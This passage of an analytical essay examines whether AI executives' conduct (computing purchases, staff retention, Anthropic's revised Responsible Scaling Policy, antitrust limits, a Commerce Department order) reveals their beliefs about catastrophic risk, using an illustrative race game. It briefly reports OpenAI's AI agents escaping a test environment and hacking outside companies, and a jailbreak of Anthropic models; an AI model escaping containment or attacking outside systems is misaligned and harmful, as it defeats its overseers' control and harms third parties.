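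Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote, "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are," in a passage quoted by The American Bazaar. He acknowledged that the investment would "enrich dictators", which he called "a real downside". But he thought that never letting a bad person profit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* contrasts this with his earlier argument that "Democracies need to be able to set the terms" on which powerful AI arrives. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's next funding round in September.

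The memo suggests that Amodei took the money while still worrying about authoritarian governments gaining from AI. An outsider who saw only the investment might have concluded that he had stopped worrying. The memo is better evidence of his beliefs than a press release because he wrote it for his staff, though he was also justifying an unpopular decision to them and could have expected a leak.

Nor does the memo show that Amodei had no choice. Anthropic had earlier declined Saudi money, according to a CNBC report cited by The American Bazaar. Amodei could have refused money from the Gulf states too and accepted a smaller company, so the need for capital made his principle harder to keep, but not impossible. The memo also concerns his view of dictators, and is not direct evidence of how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

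### Buying less than a forecast seems to justify

In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used Anthropic's conduct to question Amodei's stated beliefs. Amodei had said there was about an even chance that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years. Patel replied that anyone who believed this should buy as much computing power as possible. Anthropic was buying more cautiously than some rivals, and to Patel this seemed consistent with expecting the great economic gains to be ten years away.

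Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was fairly confident about the technology but much less sure how quickly customers would start paying for it. Data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, so Anthropic had to decide in early 2026 how much computing to buy for 2027. Its revenue was running at about $10 billion a year and had been growing tenfold annually. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion a year at the end of 2027. But if Anthropic bought $1 trillion of computing a year in expectation of this and revenue came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, it could not avoid bankruptcy.

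Amodei's reply is logically sound. Someone can think an outcome likely and still not risk the company on it, because the company could be ruined if the outcome came a year late, whereas buying too little computing would only lose it some sales. EconoTimes reports that he described the same policy in December 2025, saying Anthropic planned around a scenario near the 10th percentile for growth. His purchases are therefore a poor measure of when he expects powerful AI, and an even worse one of whether he expects it to be safe.

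A critic could object that Amodei will not accept a modest risk of bankrupting Anthropic, yet keeps building a technology that he gives a 25 percent chance of going "really, really badly". By his own logic, a small chance of ruin should outweigh a large expected gain. But Anthropic can avoid bankruptcy by buying less computing power, while rivals could still cause a catastrophe if Anthropic held back. The dispute is about premise 3, and his computing contracts do not resolve it.

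Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, interpreted the same interview as an admission that Anthropic struggles to balance safety with profit. Commercial pressure affected both sides of the computing decision. Amodei said a company without revenue could not raise money or buy more computing the next year, and one that stopped training new models would lose its customers.

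### Emmanuel Faber at Danone

Investors can also change a company's direction by getting its leader replaced. In June 2020 shareholders of the French food company Danone voted by more than 99 percent to adopt the legal status of *entreprise à mission*, which adds social and environmental goals to a company's charter. Emmanuel Faber, Danone's chairman and chief executive, had championed the change. Danone's shares fell by about a quarter that year, and the investment funds Bluebell Capital Partners and Artisan Partners called for new leadership. Artisan held about 3 percent of the company and Bluebell held less.

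On 1 March 2021 Danone's board announced that Faber would step down as chief executive but remain chairman. Two weeks later it removed him as chairman too. Danone changed course under his successor as chief executive, Antoine de Saint-Affrique, who announced a plan in 2022 to revive growth and sell weaker brands. Faber's convictions apparently did not change, since he became chair of the International Sustainability Standards Board, which writes rules for what companies tell investors about climate and other sustainability risks.

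The two funds complained mainly about Danone's returns and management, and the company kept its new legal status, so Faber's removal was not simply a defeat of the mission by investors. But it does weaken the argument that investors who buy in knowing a company's mission will tolerate what it costs them, because Danone's shareholders had voted almost unanimously for the mission nine months earlier. Anthropic's investors also knew about its mission, since Anthropic told them about its directors' balancing duty on the first page of its prospectus.

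Bluebell and Artisan succeeded with small stakes because Danone had no controlling holder and its board could expect other shareholders to support the two investors. Anthropic's public stockholders cannot repeat this while the co-founders can outvote them. The public stockholders can still sell, which would lower the share price, make raising more money more expensive for Anthropic and reduce the wealth of employees who hold its stock.

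## The need to keep staff

A frontier AI firm may have thousands of employees, but it depends most on a much smaller group who know how to train a large model. If enough of them left for a competitor, the firm would fall behind however much money and computing power it had. These employees have no formal power to stop a pause or a release, but a chief executive still has to consider how they would react to either.

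### Why a few hundred researchers matter

Training a large model takes practical knowledge, such as how to mix the data and which promising methods fail at scale. People mostly learn this by working on very large training runs, which few companies can afford. A headhunter quoted in Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* estimated that only about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. A researcher who leaves for a rival takes this knowledge along, so the move strengthens the rival and weakens the old employer.

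Ning (2026) argues in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* that companies bid for a person according to what they would lose if a competitor hired them. In July 2025, Meta was reportedly offering top researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed the offers and called them cheap compared with the value the companies create, but a Meta spokesperson denied that anyone had received a bonus that large. Pay for less famous staff is also high. Zhong (2026) puts average stock pay at OpenAI at about $1.5 million per employee in *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能*.

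Researchers do accept these offers. Within three days in June 2026, the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google DeepMind for Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the design behind today's language models, left it for OpenAI. Axios reported in August that Luke Metz was moving from OpenAI to Meta. He had left OpenAI for a start-up in 2024 and returned in 2026.

Staff departures can also change what a company does. Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, left in August with three colleagues to found a company. *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂* (Wan, 2026) cites an Axios report that Google had postponed its Gemini 3.5 Pro model partly because of low morale and lost staff. An outsider could easily have mistaken that delay for caution about risk.

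Still, a company can survive high turnover. According to Ning, Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. One resignation rarely forces a chief executive to act. A threat to resign is much stronger when many employees make it together, as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023.

AI may also be changing which employees have this power. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked, and that junior positions made up a smaller share of technical hiring. But human attention had become the bottleneck, and hiring managers put more weight on judgment. Junior staff may therefore lose influence while the few people who direct the research keep theirs.

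### The "amoral drift" argument

AI companies pay staff partly in shares, which usually vest over time, so an employee who leaves early gives up the unvested shares. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), published in the Harvard Law Review, argues that this leads employees to push for profit.

Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to abandon social commitments over time. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a clean company and plans to raise its profits by polluting. A small shareholder who dislikes pollution may sell anyway, because their decision alone will not change the outcome. The directors foresee this and start polluting first, to keep the share price high and the bidder away.

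The article argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong people. The companies limited the power of ordinary shareholders but gave large stakes to employees and suppliers, whom the article calls "superstakeholders". These groups want growth as much as any shareholder does, and they can also cripple the company by withdrawing their labor or computing power.

Shares affect an employee's attitude to risk as well as to profit. Suppose a company can choose between a safe plan that leaves it worth $100 billion and a risky one with a 40 percent chance of making it worth $400 billion and a 60 percent chance of bankruptcy. An employee on a fixed salary prefers the safe plan, since they would get no extra pay if the risky one succeeded and would lose their job if it failed. An employee with shares may prefer the risky plan, which is worth $160 billion on average. Skilled AI researchers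 also have less reason to fear bankruptcy, because they can quickly find other work.

The main evidence is the revolt over Altman's dismissal. OpenAI's staff had few chances to sell their shares, and after the dismissal outside investors began pulling out of a planned purchase of employees' shares and considered valuing the company's equity at zero. After Altman returned, employees were able to sell in February 2024 at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. The article calls its account of the revolt speculative. Employees who signed the letter calling for Altman's return may also have liked him or resented a board that would not explain itself, and their signatures don't show whether they acted for these reasons or for money.

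The authors propose giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. They acknowledge that safety is hard to measure, that whoever measured it would control employees' pay, and that shares vesting after three years would do little about dangers that appear later.

### Employees who push for caution

Much of the visible staff pressure on AI companies in 2026 was against going faster, which suggests that owning shares does not reliably make employees favour profit. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes researchers challenging their own executives over safety and politics. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees say they also helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting it, including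 a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. More than 1,000 staff across the industry signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement.

Staff were probably not the only cause. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company bases its policy positions on how quickly its technology is advancing, and people close to the companies said executives were also responding to a political backlash. In early October, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi interprets the firings as a sign that the company will tolerate only limited dissent.

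An industry-wide slowdown would also cost a shareholder less than a slowdown at their own company alone, because rivals would have to slow down too. An employee could sign a petition for an industry-wide slowdown and still leave if the chief executive ordered one only at their company. The petition is therefore only weak evidence against the "amoral drift" argument.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is better evidence against it, at least for one person. He had worked there for four months, and employees must stay for six before any shares vest. He told Axios that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value (*Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026).

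Some Anthropic staff have also promised to give much of their wealth away. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls a recruiter asking whether he would pledge two-thirds of his shares to charity, and saying that all the co-founders had done so. A pledge reduces the personal reward from growth, but it doesn't necessarily make someone more willing to accept a pause, because a person who wants to fund good causes may want the shares to be worth as much as possible.

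Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026) reports that Amodei has questioned whether newer staff are joining for the right reasons, and that Anthropic asks applicants in an interview about putting the mission ahead of the future share price. Ning reports that Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150 percent and that its researchers had typically been there for 0.8 years. If that growth took a year, at least three in five of the researchers joined during that year, when the shares were already very valuable.

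Share sales could weaken the financial motive. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* says that some employees had sold some of their shares before the company went public. Someone who has already sold enough to live on can more easily accept a fall in the share price, or resign. That helps a chief executive who wants to slow down, but it also makes staff harder to keep.

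Shares seem to give employees a real reason to oppose a costly pause at their own company, but many have other motives that matter more to them. A chief executive could lose staff who want to build if the company slowed down, or staff who are afraid of AI's risks if it sped up.

### What Coxon, Hubinger and Marks said

Coxon's departure on 8 September 2026 followed several others. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) mentions Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All Within a Decade'* reports that Alex Turner said he had left Google DeepMind in June over concerns similar to Coxon's. Fortune (2026) counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-related exit or mass statement from the leading companies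 since 2023.

Coxon had spent three years on pretraining research, mostly at OpenAI. As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. He also objected to private companies deciding alone whether to build superintelligence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his claim that many executives and senior researchers, none of whom he named, "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private.

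Hubinger, who backed Coxon, presented his estimate of more than 10 percent as personal and added that Anthropic was "trying its best". His figure is not unusual among specialists. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI, and 10 percent when asked about losing control of it.

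Samuel Marks, who leads another safety research team at Anthropic, came closest to describing chief executives' beliefs. Writing in a personal capacity, he said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He thought companies kept building it because of commercial incentives and a belief that less responsible developers would otherwise get ahead. If he is right, a company's decision to keep building AI is poor evidence that its leaders are unworried.

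These three people know far more than an outsider about what staff say to each other. Hubinger and Marks also took some risk by speaking openly, because they still worked at the company and it sold shares to the public weeks later. But all three had worked at Anthropic, and two of them were responding to the third, so they should not count as three independent witnesses. Hubinger and Marks also work on safety, and colleagues may be more likely to share their fears with them than with someone in sales.

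Their statements are also about colleagues in general. Marks did not say how he compared senior and junior staff, and even if the overall pattern were strong, someone at the top could still be unworried. Nolan reports Coxon's view that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas those at Anthropic understand them well. Coxon's testimony therefore gives more reason to think that Amodei is worried than that Altman is.

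Testimony of this kind can reasonably change an observer's starting estimate. Suppose it raises the probability that a leader has a high credence in catastrophe from 50 to 65 percent. A scheduled training run in the heavily constrained example, with its ratio of 1.15, would then lower that probability only to 62 percent, a much smaller change.

On 13 September Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." According to paddo, this statement "cost nothing and changed nothing". It may even have helped Amodei, because a chief executive has good reason to agree with as much of a resignation letter as possible when his researchers are publicly endorsing it. His agreement is therefore weak evidence of his beliefs. His estimate of 10 to 25 percent is somewhat better evidence, since he first gave it three years before Coxon resigned.

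### Retention can push either way

A chief executive who thinks catastrophe is likely might want to stop training for a year. Researchers who joined to build the most capable models might then leave for a company that was still building them, and those with unvested shares might expect the shares to lose value. Their departure would weaken the company and speed up a competitor, so the chief executive might keep training to avoid it. The risk of losing staff makes premise 2 less secure because it makes stopping harder. It also makes premise 3 less secure, because a pause that sends the best researchers to a less careful rival might not reduce the danger.

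A chief executive who thinks the danger is negligible might still fund a large safety team, give it plenty of computing power and support a bill on independent audits to keep the many employees who disagree. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep top researchers. Such measures also help with recruitment. The State of AI says that Coxon joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety.

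The earlier example can show both effects. As before, a leader who is free to choose trains on schedule with probability 0.3 if their credence is high and 0.95 if it is low. Suppose the same leader would fund a large safety programme with probability 0.8 if their credence is high and 0.2 if it is low. Suppose also that the need to keep staff forces each act 70 percent of the time, and that the two decisions are otherwise unrelated. An observer who starts at 50 percent would reach these estimates:

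| What the company does | Probability of high credence, free hand | Probability of high credence, staff pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on schedule | 24% | 45% |
| Funds a large safety programme | 80% | 55% |
| Does both | 56% | 50% |

When a company is under pressure from its staff, an observer can learn almost nothing about its chief executive's risk beliefs from seeing it both train frontier models and maintain a safety team. Frontier companies often do both, and critics tend to cite the training while defenders cite the safety team.

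## Competition between firms and the limits on slowing down alone

Chief executives of AI firms often say they cannot slow down because their competitors would carry on. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leaders of the largest firms took this position publicly in September 2026, and answers: "Each company can slow its own pace. None can slow the others." Whether a particular leader could have slowed their company depends partly on what pressure it faced to keep up with competitors.

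### Market pressure, contracts and orders

Market pressure is the usual reason a firm's conduct does not reflect its chief executive's beliefs about risk. If a rival releases a better model, customers may switch, investors may lose interest and researchers may leave. But no law requires a company to match its rivals' release dates, so a chief executive can lawfully accept those losses.

Contracts with customers create legal duties, but fairly narrow ones. A company that has promised to keep a model available may owe refunds or damages if it withdraws the model early, but the promise does not oblige it to train the next one. A government order leaves a company much less choice, because disobeying it is illegal.

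A chief executive who says the company "has to" keep up usually means market pressure, which makes slowing down expensive but not impossible. OpenAI paused its model training in July 2026, after its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Altman said the breach had forced the pause. The pause is weak evidence that he fears a catastrophe, since a leader without that fear would also want to fix a security failure of that size. But it shows that a leading firm can pause without its rivals' consent.

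### An illustrative game

A simple game with invented numbers shows why a worried leader might still race. Two firms each choose to race or slow down, and each leader would lose 100 points in a catastrophe. A worried leader puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent if both firms race, 18 percent if only one does and 5 percent if neither does. An unworried leader thinks each chance is a tenth as high. A firm loses 4 points by slowing down and gains 3 by racing while the other slows.

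For example, if a worried leader slows while the rival races, the 18 percent chance of losing 100 is an expected loss of 18, and slowing subtracts another 4, for a total of −22.

| What the two firms do | Worried leader | Unworried leader |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | −20 | −2 |
| The leader's firm races and the rival slows | −15 | +1.2 |
| The leader's firm slows and the rival races | −22 | −5.8 |
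| Both slow | −9 | −4.5 |

If the rival races, worried and unworried leaders both do better by racing, so an observer can't tell from their racing whether they are worried. If the rival slows down, a worried leader slows down too, while an unworried one races. A leader's conduct is therefore most informative about their level of worry after a competitor has slowed down.

With these numbers, neither leader is in a prisoner's dilemma, although Axios calls the companies' situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma". In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither raced. Here, the worried leader would rather slow down if the rival did, and the unworried leader prefers a race to a joint slowdown. The worried leader would face a prisoner's dilemma if racing alone gained more than 9, because that leader would then do better by racing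 even against a rival who had slowed.

With a gain of only 3, the worried leader mainly needs assurance that the rival will also slow. Slowing becomes the better choice once the chance of that exceeds 25 percent. That threshold is low for one rival but harder to reach with several. If there are four rivals, the danger falls only when all of them slow, and each is independently 70 percent likely to do so, the chance that they all will is 24 percent.

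The result that a worried leader races against a racing rival depends on the numbers assumed. Slowing alone reduces the chance of catastrophe by only 2 percentage points, while the resulting loss of market share is treated as being as bad as a 4-point increase in that chance. A leader who cared about everyone's lives might think that lost market share could never be that bad. If it were only as bad as a 1-point increase, the worried leader would slow even alone (−19 against −20) and the unworried one would still race, so racing would be evidence of low credence in catastrophe.

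On the other hand, a leader who thought the danger would be just as great if only their firm slowed down would race even if slowing down had almost no downside for the firm. Much of the disagreement about premise 3 is therefore about how much one firm's restraint would reduce the danger, and people who agree on the chance of catastrophe can disagree about that.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

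Anthropic changed its stated position on this question in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, including "fundamental destabilization of global systems". The first version, from 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

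Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally" because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

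An appendix lists when Anthropic would still delay. If it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon build a comparable "highly capable" model, it would hold back its own until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. It would also delay if it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model could make that argument and Anthropic's safeguards were worse. If a single competitor adopted a better safeguard, Anthropic would try to match it but would not necessarily delay.

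This is close to the worried leader's best strategy in the game, which is to slow if the rival slows and race if the rival races. The earlier policy was closer to a promise to slow regardless. The change does not show that Amodei had become less worried, because a worried leader could have made it after concluding that rivals would not stop. An unworried leader could also have made it, since the conditions for a delay may rarely be met. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 in blind tests of one kind of programming. Clear evidence that no competitor is close would be hard to find in such a market.

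Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes some who concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Others disputed what the company had originally promised. Under the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant pointed out that an early explanation of such policies mentioned "escape clauses" and described influencing government as the main way the policies were expected to work. Another replied that the explanation also included a promise to delay development "if needed", and that it would be odd to read this as meaning only if others delayed too.

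Even under competitive pressure, people at the company had to decide to change the policy. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. If version 3.0 was adopted through the same procedure, Amodei helped remove a constraint that would have forced him to stop.

### What antitrust law forbids

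Two worried leaders could escape the race by agreeing to slow down together, but American antitrust law makes that risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Lawyers generally hold that courts condemn agreements to limit output, like agreements to fix prices, without weighing their benefits. If Amodei and Altman privately agreed that neither company would release a new model for six months, a court might well treat the agreement that way.

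A safety motive would be a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 a society of professional engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids would lead to unsafe construction. The Court ruled against the society and held that anyone who thinks competition is bad for a particular industry should take that argument to Congress. An agreement about training rather than selling might be easier to defend, and companies in many industries lawfully develop safety standards together. Uncertainty about how a court would treat a joint pause in training still deters firms from agreeing to one.

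Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that AI developers who share safety research directly with each other risk breaking antitrust law, and suggests that a government body or private regulator should act as a go-between. Ball is a policy researcher who has since joined OpenAI.

Antitrust law explains why leaders do not sign a private pact to slow down, but it does not prevent a company from slowing down on its own, so it does not excuse a firm that never does. Courts generally protect competitors who jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition between them. Asking for binding rules is therefore the legally safest way for a worried leader to get a joint slowdown.

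### Support for binding limits

In the game, a binding agreement that slowed both firms would improve the worried leader's result from −20 to −9 and worsen the unworried leader's from −2 to −4.5. Sincere support for binding limits can therefore show a difference between the two leaders that isn't visible when both race.

It is hard to know whether support for binding limits is sincere. Suppose an unworried leader thinks endorsing a proposal raises the chance of such limits by 5 percentage points. The expected loss from endorsing it is 5 percent of 2.5, or about 0.13, and a small improvement in the company's reputation could outweigh that. Endorsements become better evidence as a law gets closer to passing and its terms become more specific.

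As LaBossiere suggested, AI companies may want regulation that shuts out competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is the bending of regulation by an industry to its own advantage. Pietsch (2025) reports in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks also said the company had caused a wave of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

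The game can include this objection. If binding limits also kept out new competitors, and that was worth 3 to an established company, the unworried leader's payoff under the limits would rise from −4.5 to −1.5. That is better than the −2 from racing, so both worried and unworried leaders would support the limits, and their support would no longer show which of them were worried. How much a leader's support reveals about their beliefs therefore depends on how the rules would affect the company proposing them.

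In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes mandatory outside testing of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. The government could block or deter the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. The proposal is hard to explain purely as an attack on small competitors, because the threshold would exempt most start-ups and the rules would apply to Anthropic's own most valuable models.

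The proposal could still favour Anthropic over near-frontier companies with less experience of safety testing. It is also milder than the agreement in the game, because a company that passed the tests could continue at full speed. A leader who was not worried about risk but expected to pass might lose very little from it. The proposal is therefore some evidence that Amodei is worried, but weaker evidence than support for a binding slowdown would be.

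### "Pacing the Frontier"

The statement "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, came closer to asking for such a slowdown, though it does not yet ask anyone to slow down. Mowshowitz reproduces it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The statement warns of "a real risk that capability development rapidly accelerates" beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It says that companies and countries are under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

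akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories that day. It had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Amodei signed as chief executive, along with several of his co-founders. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed too, as did Jacob Coxon, six weeks before he resigned. By 4 August there were more than 1,300 signatories, according to Josh Gottheimer's office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). A rough count that Mowshowitz quotes, based on LinkedIn profiles, put the share of employees who had signed at about 10 percent at Anthropic, 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google DeepMind.

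OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. The day it appeared, Zuckerberg published a rival vision in which giving everyone "personal superintelligence" would keep a few companies and governments from controlling the future. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes Altman as trying to take both sides, because OpenAI also backed investment in openly available AI while selling closed models.

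Several signatories described something like the game. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. A worried leader who learns that rivals are worried too has more reason to expect them to slow down, and in the game a leader needs to think this only more than 25 percent likely to slow down too. Jon Wolverton, a software engineer at Google, wrote that competition was holding back work on catastrophic risks, even though most leaders in the industry thought a terrible outcome uncomfortably likely. This supports the idea that worried leaders are racing, though Wolverton did not say how he knew what they thought.

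The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists opposing criticisms of the statement and finds some merit in all of them. These are complaints of regulatory capture, virtue signalling and naivety about China, and the objection that companies were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. The criticism about China matters for the game because an agreement that binds two American firms achieves much less if a third firm abroad keeps racing.

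Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, thought the statement too mild. It opens by saying that a good future "is not guaranteed", which he compared to engineers saying the same about a bridge that might well collapse. He objected that phrases such as "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's security failures to the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but defended it because plainer language would have lost many signatures.

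If people with very different fears could sign the same text, a signature is weak evidence of how high any one signer puts the risk. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories and said "they don't want a pause". Amodei's signature is consistent with his stated risk estimate of 25 percent, but a leader who put the risk at 2 percent and liked having options could also have signed.

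Even a company that cannot slow down alone can take some useful steps that require little sacrifice. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask each company to publish who inside it can stop a training run, and whether anyone has ever used or tested that power. A company could do this without slowing down or revealing technical secrets, so competition would be a poor reason to refuse.

### Charles Prince and the banks

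Charles Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, was in a similar position before the financial crisis of 2008. In 2007 banks were competing to finance company takeovers on terms very generous to the borrowers. That July, Prince told the Financial Times that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance", and that Citigroup was "still dancing".

Prince seems to have seen the danger, though many people have since quoted this as the remark of a man who did not. Hank Paulson, then US Treasury secretary, later recalled in his memoir that Prince had asked at a dinner that June whether regulators could order the banks not to take so many risks. In 2010 Prince told the official commission investigating the crisis that no single bank could credibly have withdrawn from this kind of lending.

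If Paulson remembered correctly, Prince behaved like the worried leader in the game, who races but would welcome a binding limit. His question at the dinner is better evidence of this than his testimony, because he had a reputation to repair by the time he testified in 2010.

Citigroup's worst losses came from a different business. It held tens of billions of dollars of securities backed by risky mortgages, and Prince told the commission that these holdings had not seemed dangerous enough to need his attention. Prince seems to have worried about one business and not the other, but Citigroup carried on with both, so an outsider could not have told from the bank's conduct which one worried him.

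Competing banks also had more freedom to hold back than Prince's remark suggests. JPMorgan Chase began reducing its exposure to risky mortgages in 2006, while its competitors were still buying. This is a reason to doubt chief executives who say that everyone had to take part, though it does not prove that Citigroup could have stopped financing takeovers.

### Caution under government orders

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from every customer within hours, obeying an order its leaders disagreed with. Someone who knew only about the withdrawal might have wrongly concluded that the leaders were frightened of the models.

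On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company could be sure of complying only by disabling both models for everyone.

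Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic understood that the immediate cause was a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. It replied that the jailbreak was narrow, that other companies' public models could find the same software flaws, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

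The chief executive would have had to withdraw the models whether or not they were worried about risk, so the withdrawal is almost no evidence of what they believe. Anthropic's protest is only slightly stronger evidence. It shows that the company did not publicly accept that this jailbreak was a serious danger, but a company losing sales has good reason to play down a problem, and the protest was not about the long-term risk of catastrophe.

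The protest is also weak evidence of whether Amodei's support for government power to block releases was sincere. Anthropic repeated that support in the same statement, but said the power should come from a transparent process set out in law. His proposal likewise calls for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. But a leader who was unworried about AI risk and had never meant the proposal seriously could have made the same complaint.

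Two weeks after the order, Lutnick allowed approved partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The following week he withdrew the controls on both models. techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and work with the government on procedures for future models. Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. If Anthropic holds back a later model, outsiders will therefore have to consider whether the government asked it to.

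Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI to delay a broad release of GPT-5.6, and that OpenAI then released the model in stages. This was a request, not an order, but Altman had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The staged release at least partly reflected the government's caution, though it might have looked like Altman's own.

Some observers saw the order as punishment for Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Others blamed the company's own publicity, which had presented Mythos as too dangerous to release widely. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus: "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand." If Girnus is right, Anthropic's warnings helped bring about the order that forced it to act.

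## The case that leaders shape the company and choose its constraints

If Girnus is right, Anthropic helped create a constraint that it later had to obey. Critics of AI leaders can argue that the same is true of pressure from directors, investors, staff and suppliers. They can say that chief executives have a great deal of power, accepted many of these pressures when they took the money and signed the contracts, and are free to resign. If the critics are right, the constraints are a weaker excuse than they seem, and the inference "they keep building, so they do not believe it" becomes somewhat more plausible again.

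### Managerial discretion

In 1987 the management scholars Donald Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein proposed the idea of managerial discretion, the range of choices that constraints leave open to a chief executive. They wanted to reconcile the view that companies largely reflect the people who run them with the view that habit, regulation and imitation of competitors leave those people little to decide. They argued that discretion depends on the industry, the company and the leader. A chief executive has more choices at a software company with plenty of cash than at a heavily regulated electricity supplier in debt.

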